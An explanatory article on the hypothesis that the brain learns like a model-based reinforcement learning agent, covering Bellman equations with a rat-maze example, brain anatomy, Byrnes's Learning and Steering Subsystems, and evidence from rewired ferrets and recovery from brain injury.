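# The brain as a model-based reinforcement learner, and what the hypothesis implies for AI design and for sharing neuroscience

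## Reinforcement learning and the parts of the brain involved

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from rewards and penalties, without being given the correct answers. Some of its ideas came from the study of animals, and neuroscientists now use them to describe how brains learn. One hypothesis holds that a brain learns during its lifetime much as a *model-based* reinforcement learning agent does: it builds a predictive model of its surroundings, learns which things in them are valuable, and uses both to plan. If that is right, some discoveries about the brain could also help people build more capable AI, so researchers have reason to ask which of them to publish.

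### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent that acts on its environment step by step. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which informally means the information it has about its environment, and it picks an *action*. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

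The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected *discounted return*, where the return from time *t* is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *R* is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 39% of its size. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

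A *value function* gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. (The action-value function does the same for each action in each state.) The agent has to estimate these returns from experience, so in discussions of the brain "value function" nearly always means the learned estimate. Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is a forecast of the total it will receive, so a state that brings no reward can still have a high value if reward reliably follows it.

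Some agents also have a *model* of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares these two predictions to knowing that a left turn at this intersection leads to Cedar Street and knowing how desirable Cedar Street is. If the agent has learned the model, people often call it a *world model*.

### The Bellman equation, with a rat

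Values of neighbouring states have to fit together. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts the fit in symbols:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\bigr)$$

The left side is the value of state *s* under policy π. On the right, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in that state, and p(s′,r|s,a) is the probability that the action then leads to state *s′* with reward *r*. A state's value is therefore the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and their possible outcomes.

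Sutton and Barto's example of an imaginary rat in a small maze, adapted from the neuroscientists Niv, Joel and Dayan, is useful for trying out the equation. The rat starts at junction A, where a left turn leads to junction B and a right turn to junction C. From B, left leads to an empty box and right to a box with a reward of 4. From C, left leads to a reward of 2 and right to a reward of 3. The junctions hold no reward.

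If γ is 0.9 and the rat takes either branch with equal probability at every junction, B is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and C is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. The rat needs only those two numbers to calculate that A is worth ½ × 0.9 × 2 + ½ × 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.025, and doesn't have to trace every path to its end.

If the rat instead always takes the best turn available, the only change to the equation is that the average over actions becomes a maximum. B rises to 4, C to 3, and A to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. B is now the better junction, whereas C was better when the rat chose its turns by coin toss. A value always depends on the policy as well as the state, so a place can look poor just because the agent hasn't yet worked out what to do there.

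| Junction | Value with random turns | Value with best turns | Value with best turns after the door at B closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.025 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

### When a familiar road closes

Model-free and model-based learning differ in the last column of the table. Suppose the rat knows the maze thoroughly and runs left, then right, to the box with 4. The experimenter then shuts the door to that box, and a rat that runs up to the door gets nothing and goes back to the start.

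*Model-free reinforcement learning* means learning from reward by storing how well states or actions have turned out, without predicting their consequences. The model-free rat has the number 3.6 on file for turning left at A and 2.7 for turning right. It has no record of where either turn leads. A simple learning rule shifts each stored number, say, a quarter of the way toward the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best number on file for the next junction. After the first failed run, the entry for turning right at B drops from 4 to 3, but the entry for turning left at A has not moved, because nothing had yet gone wrong when the rat passed through B's entrance. Over the next three runs that entry slides to 3.38, 3.04 and 2.66. Only then does it fall below 2.7, and on the fifth run the rat turns right. (The quarter is arbitrary. A faster rate means fewer wasted runs and jumpier estimates.)

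*Model-based reinforcement learning* is learning from reward in which the agent also learns how the world responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to choose. After bumping once into a door that blocks its path through a maze, a model-based rat changes one entry in its model, recomputes its route, and turns right on the next run. Sutton and Barto also describe a rat that an experimenter places directly in a goal box where the reward has dropped from 4 to 1. A rat that plans can change its route after that one visit, even though it has never run the maze to the smaller reward.

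The idea that an animal might do this predates the algorithms. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who imagined an organism that carries a "small scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there first. In engineering, a main reason to use model-based methods is data efficiency, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of learning methods for controlling machines.

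An agent can also do both kinds of learning at once. In a design called Dyna, the agent updates its stored values after every real step and records what happened in a model. It then uses the model to simulate more steps and updates its values from those too. Sutton and Barto tested such agents in a maze of 47 states. The agent that simulated no steps took about 25 trips through the maze to reach near-optimal performance. An agent that simulated five steps for each real step took about five trips, and one that simulated fifty took three.

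A model-based agent can still get stuck at a roadblock. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, the short path closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens at the far end of the barrier. Both of the planning agents they tested wandered behind the barrier for a while, earning nothing, because the new gap wasn't in their models and they had to find it by chance. In a third maze, the old route stayed open and a shortcut appeared. The ordinary Dyna agent never switched to the shortcut, and more planning made it even less likely to look, since its model had a wall in that spot. The agent that did find the shortcut got a small imaginary bonus for trying actions it hadn't tried in a long time. The advantage of a model-based agent is that it can use new information everywhere it matters as soon as it has it, but getting that information is a separate problem.

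### Actor and critic

An *actor-critic* design uses separate learned parts for choosing and evaluating. The actor holds the policy and proposes actions, while the critic holds the value function and estimates how good things are. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), the critic provides an error signal, roughly how much better or worse things went than it estimated, and the actor uses that signal to improve the policy.

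Suppose a rat in the maze with all doors open chooses its turns by coin toss, and its critic has learned the values in the first column. When the rat turns right at B, it gets 4 where the critic had estimated 2. The signal is +2, so the actor becomes more likely to turn right at B. At A, a right turn leads to C, which is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 from A. This exceeds the critic's estimate of 2.025 for A, so the actor also becomes more likely to turn right there, even though turning left is better in the long run. As the rat gets better at B, the critic's estimate for B rises toward 4. Provided the rat still sometimes goes left at A, the signals at A then change sign and the actor learns to turn left. The actor and critic keep correcting each other, which makes the method powerful but somewhat hard to follow.

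An agent can have an actor and a critic with or without a world model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* classes actor-critic methods as model-free, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. But an actor-critic agent that has a world model can train both the actor and the critic on imagined experience.

### A short tour of the brain

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that send electrical pulses down a long fibre called an axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the pulse usually releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next cell. Synapses get stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists regard this as one of the main physical mechanisms of learning. The strength of a synapse corresponds to a weight, one of the adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network.

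The **cerebral cortex**, the folded outer sheet of the brain, gets most of its sensory input through the thalamus, a relay near the brain's centre, and sends axons to nearly all the regions below it. In standard accounts, it handles perception, voluntary movement, language and deliberate thought. The **hippocampus**, a curled structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, exchanges signals with much of the cortex through a neighbouring strip of cortex. It is best known for memory of events and places. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* recounts O'Keefe and Nadel's argument that the hippocampus works as a cognitive map, which lets an animal navigate flexibly by place and not just follow cues.

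The **striatum** is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters deep in the forebrain. It receives axons from essentially the whole cortex. Sutton and Barto summarise the usual view that the upper (dorsal) part mainly influences which action to take, while the lower (ventral) part processes reward, including how good or bad a sensation is.

The striatum is part of a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. The output clusters of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus. When cortical signals excite certain cells in the striatum, those cells silence the output clusters, which frees the thalamus to excite the cortex again. *Keep focussing*, which reports a simulation of this circuit in a humanoid robot, takes this release from inhibition to be the core of how the basal ganglia select among competing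 inputs. A second, indirect pathway strengthens the inhibition of the thalamus. According to *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us*, five such loops run in parallel, some for movement, others for thinking and motivation. This account is the textbook picture from the 1990s, and *The subcortical belly of sleep* cautions that newer anatomical work has superseded it, so the two pathways are best treated as a first sketch.

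**Midbrain dopamine neurons** sit in two clusters, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, and send their axons mostly to the striatum and the frontal cortex. According to Sutton and Barto, a single axon makes roughly 500,000 synaptic contacts. Dopamine has a well-established role in motivation and in learning from reward. The leading idea about its role in learning is that it signals the difference between predicted and actual reward. Loss of these neurons causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease.

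The **hypothalamus**, a small region under the thalamus, connects with the brainstem and with the pituitary gland, through which it controls many of the body's hormones. It is best known for regulating hunger, thirst, body temperature, sexual behaviour and other functions needed for survival and reproduction. The **brainstem** joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and carries most of the traffic between them. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going and runs many reflexes, such as turning the eyes toward a sudden movement. Its top portion is the midbrain, so the midbrain dopamine neurons are part of the brainstem. On the hypothesis, the hypothalamus and brainstem matter because much of their wiring is innate and could supply the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

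These one-line descriptions of what each part of the brain does are crude. Sutton and Barto note that reward-related activity appears in nearly every part of the brain, and that different reward-related signals are hard to tell apart because they tend to rise and fall together.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the disagreement over whether the brain does reinforcement learning comes from people meaning different things by the claim. The usual way to distinguish these meanings is to use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, as described in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*. The *computational* level describes what a system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level describes its representations and the steps it performs on them, and the *implementational* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

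The scheme grew out of long conversations between Marr and Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. Poggio recalls that he and a colleague had earlier divided the study of the fly's visual system into circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing "behaviour" with "computation". Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* listed four levels rather than three, with the extra one for an algorithm already committed to particular mechanisms.

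The two rats show why the levels matter. The model-free rat and the model-based rat run exactly the same route as long as nobody touches the doors. An observer can tell that both compute the turns that bring the most discounted food, which is a claim at the computational level. To find out which algorithm either rat uses, an experimenter has to shut a door or change a reward. Which parts of the brain carry out that algorithm is a further question. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, for instance, proposed that the dorsal striatum works as an actor and the ventral striatum helps to make up a critic. They could be wrong about the location while the brain still has an actor and a critic somewhere else. The brain might also learn from reward very effectively with no such split at all.

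*Computational Psychiatry* points out that the levels constrain each other, because some calculations are so laborious for neurons that a brain has to approximate them. A neuron can fire at most some hundreds of times a second, so a rat can't be using an algorithm that needs a million sequential steps before every turn in the maze, even if that algorithm predicts the rat's choices well.

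## What the hypothesis claims, in weaker and stronger forms

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has posted about the brain since 2020, offers a very modest version of the hypothesis. It makes four claims, which he illustrates with a ball.

The brain has a model, so someone who sets off for a toy shop expects that she can buy a ball there. Prediction errors update the model. If she expects a ball to bounce and it lands with a thud, she won't expect that ball to bounce next time. The model informs decisions, so if she wants a bouncy ball, she buys a different one. Good and bad outcomes also change later behaviour. If she drops the ball on her foot to see what happens and it hurts, doing it again will seem like a bad idea, and she probably won't.

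That is all Byrnes means when he says the brain does model-based reinforcement learning. The label covers many algorithms that differ a lot in their details, and he doesn't think any algorithm AI researchers have published is exactly the one the brain runs.

The purchase is the most informative of these examples because the shopper works out that she doesn't want the dud ball from watching it fail to bounce, without ever having bought it and regretted it. A purely model-free shopper would have to take the ball home and be disappointed, perhaps several times, like the rat that kept running to the closed door.

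The sore foot is much weaker evidence, because an animal can learn from punishment without a brain. Horridge found such learning in decapitated cockroaches and locusts. In a typical experiment, the experimenter runs fine wires into two legs from different insects. Whenever the first leg stretches far enough to touch salt water, both legs get a shock, wherever the second leg happens to be. When the legs are later tested separately, the first stays bent enough to avoid the shock significantly more often than the second. If that counts as reinforcement learning, the claim that human brains do it too is a weak one.

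Even so, some researchers reject part of the modest version, at least for animals. Lind and Jon-And argued that animals remember sequences too poorly to simulate events in their heads, and that associative learning better explains the experiments that seem to show otherwise. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors, 2025) disputes this. Lind and Jon-And's argument is harder to make about people, who can explain their choices.

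### From Doya to Byrnes

Neuroscientists had most of the parts of this hypothesis long before Byrnes. Researchers had traditionally thought that the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, were for controlling movement, but evidence was growing that both also take part in thinking. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, Doya (1999) suggested asking how each region learns instead of what it is for.

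His answer was that the cerebellum does supervised learning, in which a teaching signal gives the size and direction of each error. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, in which the teaching signal is a single number. The cortex does unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in its input without a teaching signal. The cerebellum's wiring fits supervised learning rather well. Each of its Purkinje cells receives about 200,000 ordinary inputs and one "climbing fibre", whose activity tracks errors in movement. When the climbing fibre and an ordinary input are active together, the synapse from that input weakens.

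Doya then combined the three into an agent. The cortex represents the current state, the basal ganglia evaluate it, and the cerebellum supplies models that predict what will happen. This agent is already a model-based reinforcement learner, but its model is in the cerebellum, while Byrnes puts the model mainly in the cortex. The three roles now look less separate, because the cerebellum is connected to the basal ganglia and seems to take part in processing reward.

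Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain has two controllers. They placed the model-free controller in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. The model-based controller searches through a tree of possible futures and relies on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and regions connected to it.

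Their evidence came mostly from rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters made the food less attractive, either by letting the rats fill up on it or by pairing it with illness. They then tested whether the rats still pressed the lever, withholding the food so that the rats couldn't learn anything new during the test. Moderately trained rats pressed less, but extensively trained rats kept pressing out of habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum didn't form the habit, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, kept pressing even after only moderate training.

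Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever controller has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training that is tree search, because it makes better use of limited experience. But each extra step of the search adds some error, so after long training the model-free controller's stored value can be more reliable. If a rat has to learn two actions for two different foods, it gets less experience with each, so tree search should control its behavior for longer. Rats in such experiments do remain sensitive to a change in the food, even after extensive training.

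The simulation reproduced this pattern, but Daw and colleagues wanted to explain why there are two controllers and didn't try for a close numerical fit. Collins and Cockburn later warned that mapping the two kinds of algorithm too confidently onto the brain can distort researchers' questions. For instance, a rat that stops pressing must have used what it knew about the food, but it might have done so without searching a tree.

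In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that evolution probably built many highly specific *cost functions* to train the brain, as Marblestone recalls in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Each one scores how badly some part of the cortex is doing at what the animal needs to learn. On this view, evolution has to specify much more than the single reward signal of a textbook agent.

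Byrnes drew on several of these ideas in his posts and then in a 15-part series completed in 2022 and revised in 2026. In his version, the cortex, the striatum and some other regions learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* compares an AI built on the brain's principles to an actor-critic agent with a world model and a value function that produces several numbers instead of one.

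### Stronger claims and what would refute them

The series claims a good deal more than the ball examples do, and parts of it could be wrong while others are right.

One stronger claim is that the world model, the value estimates and the source of reward are separate parts. Byrnes argues in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that a brain needs to avoid wishful thinking. If the reward from a beautiful ocean view trained the visual system, the system would learn to see ocean views everywhere. Training it to predict its next input avoids this problem, because seeing an imaginary ocean leads to bad predictions. Byrnes later limited the argument to low-level sensory processing and to the direct effects of reward.

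This is a good reason to build a brain that way, but brains may not have evolved that way. The claim would be hard to defend if the same cells predicted both what will happen and how good it will be, and learned both from the same signals, so that no injury or drug could disturb one without the other. The rat experiments don't settle this, because they separate two ways of choosing an action, not a model from a value estimate.

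A more specific claim is that the cortex holds the model and the striatum learns value from dopamine. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes describes many predictors side by side in the striatum and neighbouring regions. Each sends signals down to the hypothalamus and brainstem and gets signals back through a dopamine neuron. One might predict pain in the arm, another might predict goosebumps, and another is essentially the value function.

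Others assign these functions to different brain regions. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) places both decision systems in the basal ganglia. In *Eli Sennesh talks about bridging predictive coding and NeuroAI* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to say that prediction is a major function of *sensory* cortex, but he doesn't commit to a view on the rest of the cortex. Raw sensory input enters the cortex at the fourth of its six layers. That layer is thin or missing in many motor and higher areas, so if predictions have to be compared with sensory input there, those areas must be doing something else. Sennesh also likes a proposal by the neuroscientist Rajesh Rao that would avoid this problem, since some input from the thalamus can reach the cortex without going through layer four.

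It would be hard to maintain that the cortex holds the model if animals could still foresee the consequences of their actions when the cortex wasn't working. The claim that the striatum learns values from dopamine would be in similar trouble if animals learned values normally when no dopamine reached the striatum. Daw and colleagues describe a partial case of the second kind, in which rats that had lost the dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum still learned the lever task fairly normally. The rest of the striatum still had its dopamine, so the claim survives, but the dorsolateral striatum can't be responsible for everything the rats learned about value.

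The next claim concerns the learning rule. *Temporal-difference learning* updates value estimates at each moment instead of waiting for the final outcome. It uses the *reward prediction error*, which Doya writes as

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(x(t)) - V(x(t-1))$$

Here *r* is the reward, *x* is the state and *V* is its estimated value. The error is the reward received, plus the future reward the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. The model-free rat in the maze used a rule of this kind. On its second failed run, the value of the best turn at B had fallen to 3, so the error for turning left at A was 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 3.6 = −0.9. The rat changed its stored value for that turn by a quarter of the error.

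The brain might learn values by a rule other than temporal-difference learning. Dopamine researchers discussed a rival "causal association" account on a podcast from The Transmitter (2024). Byrnes once suggested, following a model by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning, but in his series he brings back a variant of it. In this variant, signals from the brainstem sometimes override a predictor, which learns to anticipate them. Otherwise, the predictor's own output serves as its target, which trains it to keep the output steady. The rest of his account didn't have to change much either way, so evidence against temporal-difference learning would not be enough to refute it.

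Byrnes's boldest claim is that algorithms of this sort could do everything human intelligence can do. Brain experiments could count against this by finding some other mechanism that people can't think without, though engineers might still find a substitute for it. A failed attempt to build such a system wouldn't disprove the claim, because the builders might have got a detail wrong. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a variation that nobody has invented yet, so the failures of existing model-based agents don't disprove the claim either, but this also makes it difficult to test.

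### Is it "reinforcement learning"?

Sennesh and Byrnes have argued about whether to use the term for the brain at all. Byrnes wrote a summary of the argument, which Sennesh hasn't necessarily endorsed. According to the summary, Sennesh objects to the term because it suggests that reward is something in the environment, when the brain has to make its own reward from internal signals. Sennesh also objects that the term suggests the brain maximises a discounted sum of future rewards.

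Byrnes likes the term "reinforcement learning" because he thinks that if someone posted the brain's algorithm online, AI researchers would all call it that and put it in their textbooks. Psychologists were also talking about reinforcement long before AI existed, as in Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that lead to satisfying results. Byrnes concedes that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now call by that name. He thinks he should say "the brain's Bellman-solving system" when he talks to Sennesh, and expects that they would then more or less agree.

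The complaint about where reward comes from does seem to be about how to define "agent". *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) describes a version of reinforcement learning in which reward comes from an internal environment, so it can reflect states such as thirst. If the "agent" is only the part of the brain that learns, then the hypothalamus is part of the agent's environment, even though it is inside the same skull.

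Discounting is a different matter. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles*, developed a theory in which the brain minimises its average cost over an unlimited time. Their version of the Bellman equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$H^*(t) = \bigl(J(t) - \bar{J}\bigr) + \min_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[H^*(t+1)\bigr]$$

*J(t)* is the cost at this step and *J̄* is its long-run average, so the first term measures how much worse than usual things are now. *H\** adds up these differences from now on, assuming the brain chooses the best action *a* at every step. There is no discount factor γ, so later costs count as much as early ones.

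An animal that discounts future rewards can choose differently from one that maximises its average reward. Suppose a bird can repeat either two-minute trips that bring back one berry each or five-minute trips that bring back four, indefinitely. The short trips average 0.5 berries a minute and the long ones 0.8, so a bird that maximises its average takes the long trips. If the bird instead discounts with a γ of 0.5 per minute, the short trips are worth about 0.67 and the long ones about 0.26, so it takes the short ones. Sennesh and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience and ecology that animals often maximise an average rate of reward. But AI researchers also have average-reward methods, which they count as reinforcement learning, so Sennesh could be right about discounting without giving Byrnes a reason to stop using the term.

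The disagreement over "model-based" is also partly about the term's definition and partly about how the brain works. Many AI researchers take it to mean that an agent simulates the future one step at a time. Byrnes uses it more broadly, and he doubts that the brain has this procedure built in, although people may learn it as a deliberate strategy. Daw and colleagues, by contrast, describe their prefrontal controller as chaining together predictions about successive actions.

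Researchers also disagree about whether expecting and wanting are separate. Sennesh's theory is a form of *active inference*, in which an animal acts to make its predictions come true. In some versions, the animal's preferences are themselves predictions: it "expects" to be warm, and moves toward the fire to avoid being surprised. Sennesh and colleagues instead use one model to predict what will happen and another, *R*, to give high probability to the states the animal prefers. They define the cost of a state as −log *R*, so a preferred state has a low cost, and point out that this is the reward function from one kind of reinforcement learning with the sign flipped. On this point their theory is closer to Byrnes's than to the versions of active inference that merge the two models.

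Sennesh has a more general worry, which applies to his own field as much as to Byrnes, that researchers who fit only their favourite model can't tell which one the brain uses. He told Middlebrooks that a reinforcement learning model and a *drift-diffusion* model, in which the brain accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, have both fit the same decision experiments well. He wants researchers to write down the competing models, fit each to the same data and compare the results. They also need an experiment in which the models predict different things. At a γ of 0.9, for example, the discounting bird would choose the long trips too, so nobody could tell it from a bird that maximises its average.

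## What is learned in a lifetime and what evolution supplies

Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex and striatum learn from scratch. That would mean the genome supplies a learner and a way to train it, and adults learn nearly everything they know within their own lifetimes. If he is wrong, some of that knowledge evolved over millions of years, and anyone trying to copy the brain may have to rediscover it.

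### What counts as learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal survive and reproduce no more often than chance would. They become useful only through learning within that animal's life.

A neural network with random weights fits the definition, even if its architecture is elaborate and makes some patterns far easier to learn than others. Many image-recognition networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, but they still can't tell a cat from a teapot until someone trains them. Byrnes would say the cortex fits the definition even if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches, although he doesn't think it is like that.

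A memory that starts empty also fits this description. Remembering where it found food helps an animal, but only after it has found some. Byrnes thinks of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as very sophisticated memories that start empty.

A newborn sucks when something touches the roof of its mouth, a reflex that is useful from the first day of life. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, the circuit behind any unlearned reflex like this must be somewhere other than the cortex, striatum or cerebellum.

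Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, the general ability of brain circuits to change. In one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, a connection gets stronger each time the mouse wins a fight, and the mouse becomes more aggressive. The connection acts as a counter of wins that adjusts a behaviour the mouse already has. Scaling up a learning algorithm usually makes it work better, but it's hard to say what scaling up a counter would mean.

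A learned behaviour can still be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird experiments until it sings well. It has learned the song from scratch, but a biologist could reasonably call the song instinctive.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the **Learning Subsystem**. It includes the striatum, the cerebellum, and the whole cortex, broadly defined to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala (a cluster of cells best known for its role in fear). The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. The **Steering Subsystem** is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes used to say that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, but in 2024 he lowered this to "over 90%" after removing the thalamus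 and the pallidum (part of the basal ganglia) from the list.

Many animals process the same sensory input in both subsystems. In a mouse, visual signals go to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus in the midbrain. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have used the visual cortex to make a mouse flee approaching birds. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise such birds, but which neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so the genome can't connect them to an escape circuit in advance. A mouse also needs a learned system, because no fixed detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree.

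This division resembles the "triune brain", a 1960s theory in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. That theory is wrong because the earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex. Byrnes thinks both subsystems existed half a billion years ago and have grown unequally since. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. Byrnes takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence needs a large Learning Subsystem. The percentages fit that idea, but they would be the same if the extra tissue came with built-in knowledge.

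### How uniform is the cortex?

The cortex does many different jobs, but its tissue looks broadly similar throughout. The *cortical uniformity* hypothesis is that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm.

Some parts of the cortex have three layers instead of six, and the thickness of the layers and the shapes of the neurons also vary between areas. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, because three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. An engineer can shrink part of a neural network bit by bit and have a working learner at every stage, but nobody can turn one algorithm into an unrelated one that way.

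If all areas run the same algorithm but do different jobs, the obvious explanation is that they have learned different things. Byrnes says he can't see how else to make sense of uniformity. But two artificial networks can have identical architectures while one recognises faces and the other translates French, because their weights differ. Anatomists who find the same layers in two areas have compared only the architectures, so evolution might still have given the two areas different and useful starting weights.

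The size of the genome makes this harder to believe. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or under 8 billion bits, while the cerebellum alone has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. Even if the entire genome were used to describe these cells, there would be less than a fifth of a bit for each one.

Byrnes thinks granule cells don't need individual instructions because their local wiring is random. Each cell combines a few nearby inputs, and with enough cells, some of the combinations are useful. The next neurons in line have to learn which ones, since this couldn't have been specified in advance. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells, but Byrnes isn't sure the same is true of vertebrates. Many areas of the cortex also have granule cells, but some don't, so this argument is stronger for the cerebellum than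 for the cortex as a whole.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

The best-known experiments on how much an area's input matters began with surgery on newborn ferrets. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes, surgeons damaged a region where many axons from the eye normally end and cut the nerve fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus. Axons from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which kept its usual connection to the auditory cortex and so began sending it visual signals.

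The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex in several ways. Auditory cortex normally contains a map of sound frequencies, but Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a map of the retina there instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and neurons that respond best to the same angle are grouped together. The rewired auditory cortex had such groups too, and its neurons were as selective as those in normal visual cortex.

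The layout was less orderly than in normal visual cortex. The groups form "pinwheels", in which the preferred angle rotates around a central point. Normal visual cortex had 4.5 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, and rewired auditory cortex had 1.1. The sideways connections within the cortex had also changed. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot, it labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in visual cortex, 12 in rewired auditory cortex and only 4 in normal auditory cortex. But the rewired patches were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex.

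Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a test of whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. The experimenters rewired only one hemisphere. They trained the animals to go one way when shown a light in the normal hemisphere's field of view and the other way when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went the way they had learned for light, which indicates that they did not take it for a sound.

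The experimenters also destroyed parts of the brain to check which pathway the animals were using. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces results from one ferret. Damaging the normal visual pathway made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the animal's ability to detect light while leaving its response to sound intact.

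These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution filled the auditory cortex with content useful only for hearing. But they don't show that the cortex was useless before it learned. The ferrets were tested as adults, after a great deal of visual experience, so nobody had observed what the cortex did before then. Visual and auditory cortex might both start life with the same useful circuit for detecting changes in a signal.

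The experimenters suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on any kind of input. Makin and Krakauer use this to argue that the auditory cortex never took on a new kind of computation. They add that detecting a light doesn't require the orientation map, so the map may not have helped the ferrets see. The ferrets could also tell coarse gratings from fine ones, which takes more than detecting a light but doesn't require telling angles apart. Makin and Krakauer's reading counts against the idea that the cortex can become anything, and it comes close to the cortical uniformity that Byrnes's argument needs.

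### Recovery after injury

Some infants recover fully from brain damage that would leave an adult disabled. If spare cortex can learn the work of lost cortex, the lost part probably held no irreplaceable innate knowledge. Byrnes infers from such recoveries that part of the brain's innate architecture isn't necessary for intelligence. He also points out that some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum.

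But an injured brain can recover without any tissue taking on a new function. Makin and Krakauer discuss an experiment on the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch, where each whisker has its own patch. Researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker with a small stroke. Some neurons in the neighbouring patches already responded to that whisker before the stroke. They later responded more strongly, but only if the researchers plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one. No neurons switched from other whiskers to replace the ones that had died.

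An infant's brain may be more flexible than the brains of these mice, though Makin and Krakauer doubt that the cortex can ever take on unrelated functions. Recovery is weak evidence for learning from scratch, because tissue that could already perform part of a lost function would also help an infant recover it.

### Where the brain keeps its variety

In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that evolution should have produced more kinds of cell in the Steering Subsystem than in the Learning Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem needs only a fairly generic structure and a rule for changing it, but the Steering Subsystem needs special circuits for all the things that matter to a species, such as acorns for squirrels.

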